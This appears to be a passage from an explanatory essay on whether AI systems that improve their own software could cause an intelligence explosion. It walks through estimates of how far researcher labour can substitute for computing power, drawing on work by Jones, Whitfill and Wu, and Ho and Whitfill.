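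Jones's main evidence for θ is his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, in which a team's impact was closer to that of its weaker members. For the median field, θ was about −1. But that study compared people with different records, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when AI replaces people. Jones also notes that computers became vastly better than people at arithmetic, but economics did not progress nearly as fast.

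Another weakness of the model is that it keeps the list of tasks fixed, even though a good idea can make a task unnecessary. Once Yang and Hu's group worked out how to transfer settings from small networks to large ones, labs no longer needed to tune the large ones by trial and error. If superhuman researchers found many such shortcuts, a limit based on today's tasks would be too low.

The limits also differ between fields. Jones expects superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking, but drug development or particle physics much less. People disagree about where AI research falls between these extremes.

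### Would a shortage of chips stop an intelligence explosion?

If labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, AI researchers who improve their own software might cause runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for having too few chips, but if it is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping because experiments become the bottleneck. Jones's θ = −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.

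Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of computing power and staff changed as one became cheaper relative to the other. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means labour can easily replace computing power. Their second was −0.10, which means labour can't replace computing power at all. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the margin of error includes zero.

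The two estimates differ because the first counts raw computing power, while the second counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest model. Computing power became much cheaper, and companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it, as we would expect if computing power can replace people. Experiments near the size of the largest model became more expensive, because the largest models grew faster than the price of computing power fell. Companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

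Whitfill and Wu prefer the second estimate and conclude that limited computing power could be a major obstacle to an intelligence explosion. They don't put much weight on this conclusion, because the data involved a lot of guesswork. For example, they assumed that every company split its computing power between research and training its models in the same ratio as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. The method also assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of people and chips, which may not hold when they are growing as fast as they can hire. And it treats all labour as equally good, so it can't show whether better researchers would need fewer chips.

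Even an elasticity of exactly 1 would make an explosion much harder. Anson Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research input at leading labs. At that elasticity, a millionfold increase in labour would raise research input only a hundredfold. They also calculate that the shortage of chips would cut r, the measure of whether software progress can sustain its own acceleration, to a third of what it would otherwise be. All their central estimates of r would then fall below 1, so progress would not keep accelerating.

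Ho and Whitfill think that better data will help more than further modelling, and propose several experiments. A lab could give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and see how much each group discovers. It could also check how often methods that work in small models still work in large ones. If they usually do, computing power is less of an obstacle, because small experiments need little of it. Some of these tests would need enough chips to train a leading model, so few organisations could run them.

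The main reply to the chip-shortage argument is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can pick more promising ones, as the research on taste suggests, and make each one smaller. If a researcher can learn as much from a model a thousandth the size of the largest, the computing power for one full-scale experiment is enough for a thousand small ones.

But a one-off saving of this kind doesn't remove the obstacle. Suppose better algorithms let a lab use the same chips to train a model equivalent to one ten times as large. An experiment at a thousandth of the new model's scale then uses as much compute as one at a thousandth of the old model's scale did, so the lab can't run any more of them than before. For the number of useful experiments to keep growing, researchers have to keep getting better at learning from small models. If every doubling of software efficiency let them learn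 as much from experiments 20% smaller, they could run about nine times as many after ten doublings.

The transformer's history gives some support to each side. Its advantage was much larger in large models, so a lab that ran only one small test would have underestimated it badly. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the growing advantage by training models of several small sizes and extending the trend. A researcher who knew to look for a trend could have predicted much of the gain without training a large model. The prediction is only reliable if the trend continues, so a lab would probably still want at least one large experiment before relying on it for a completely new design.
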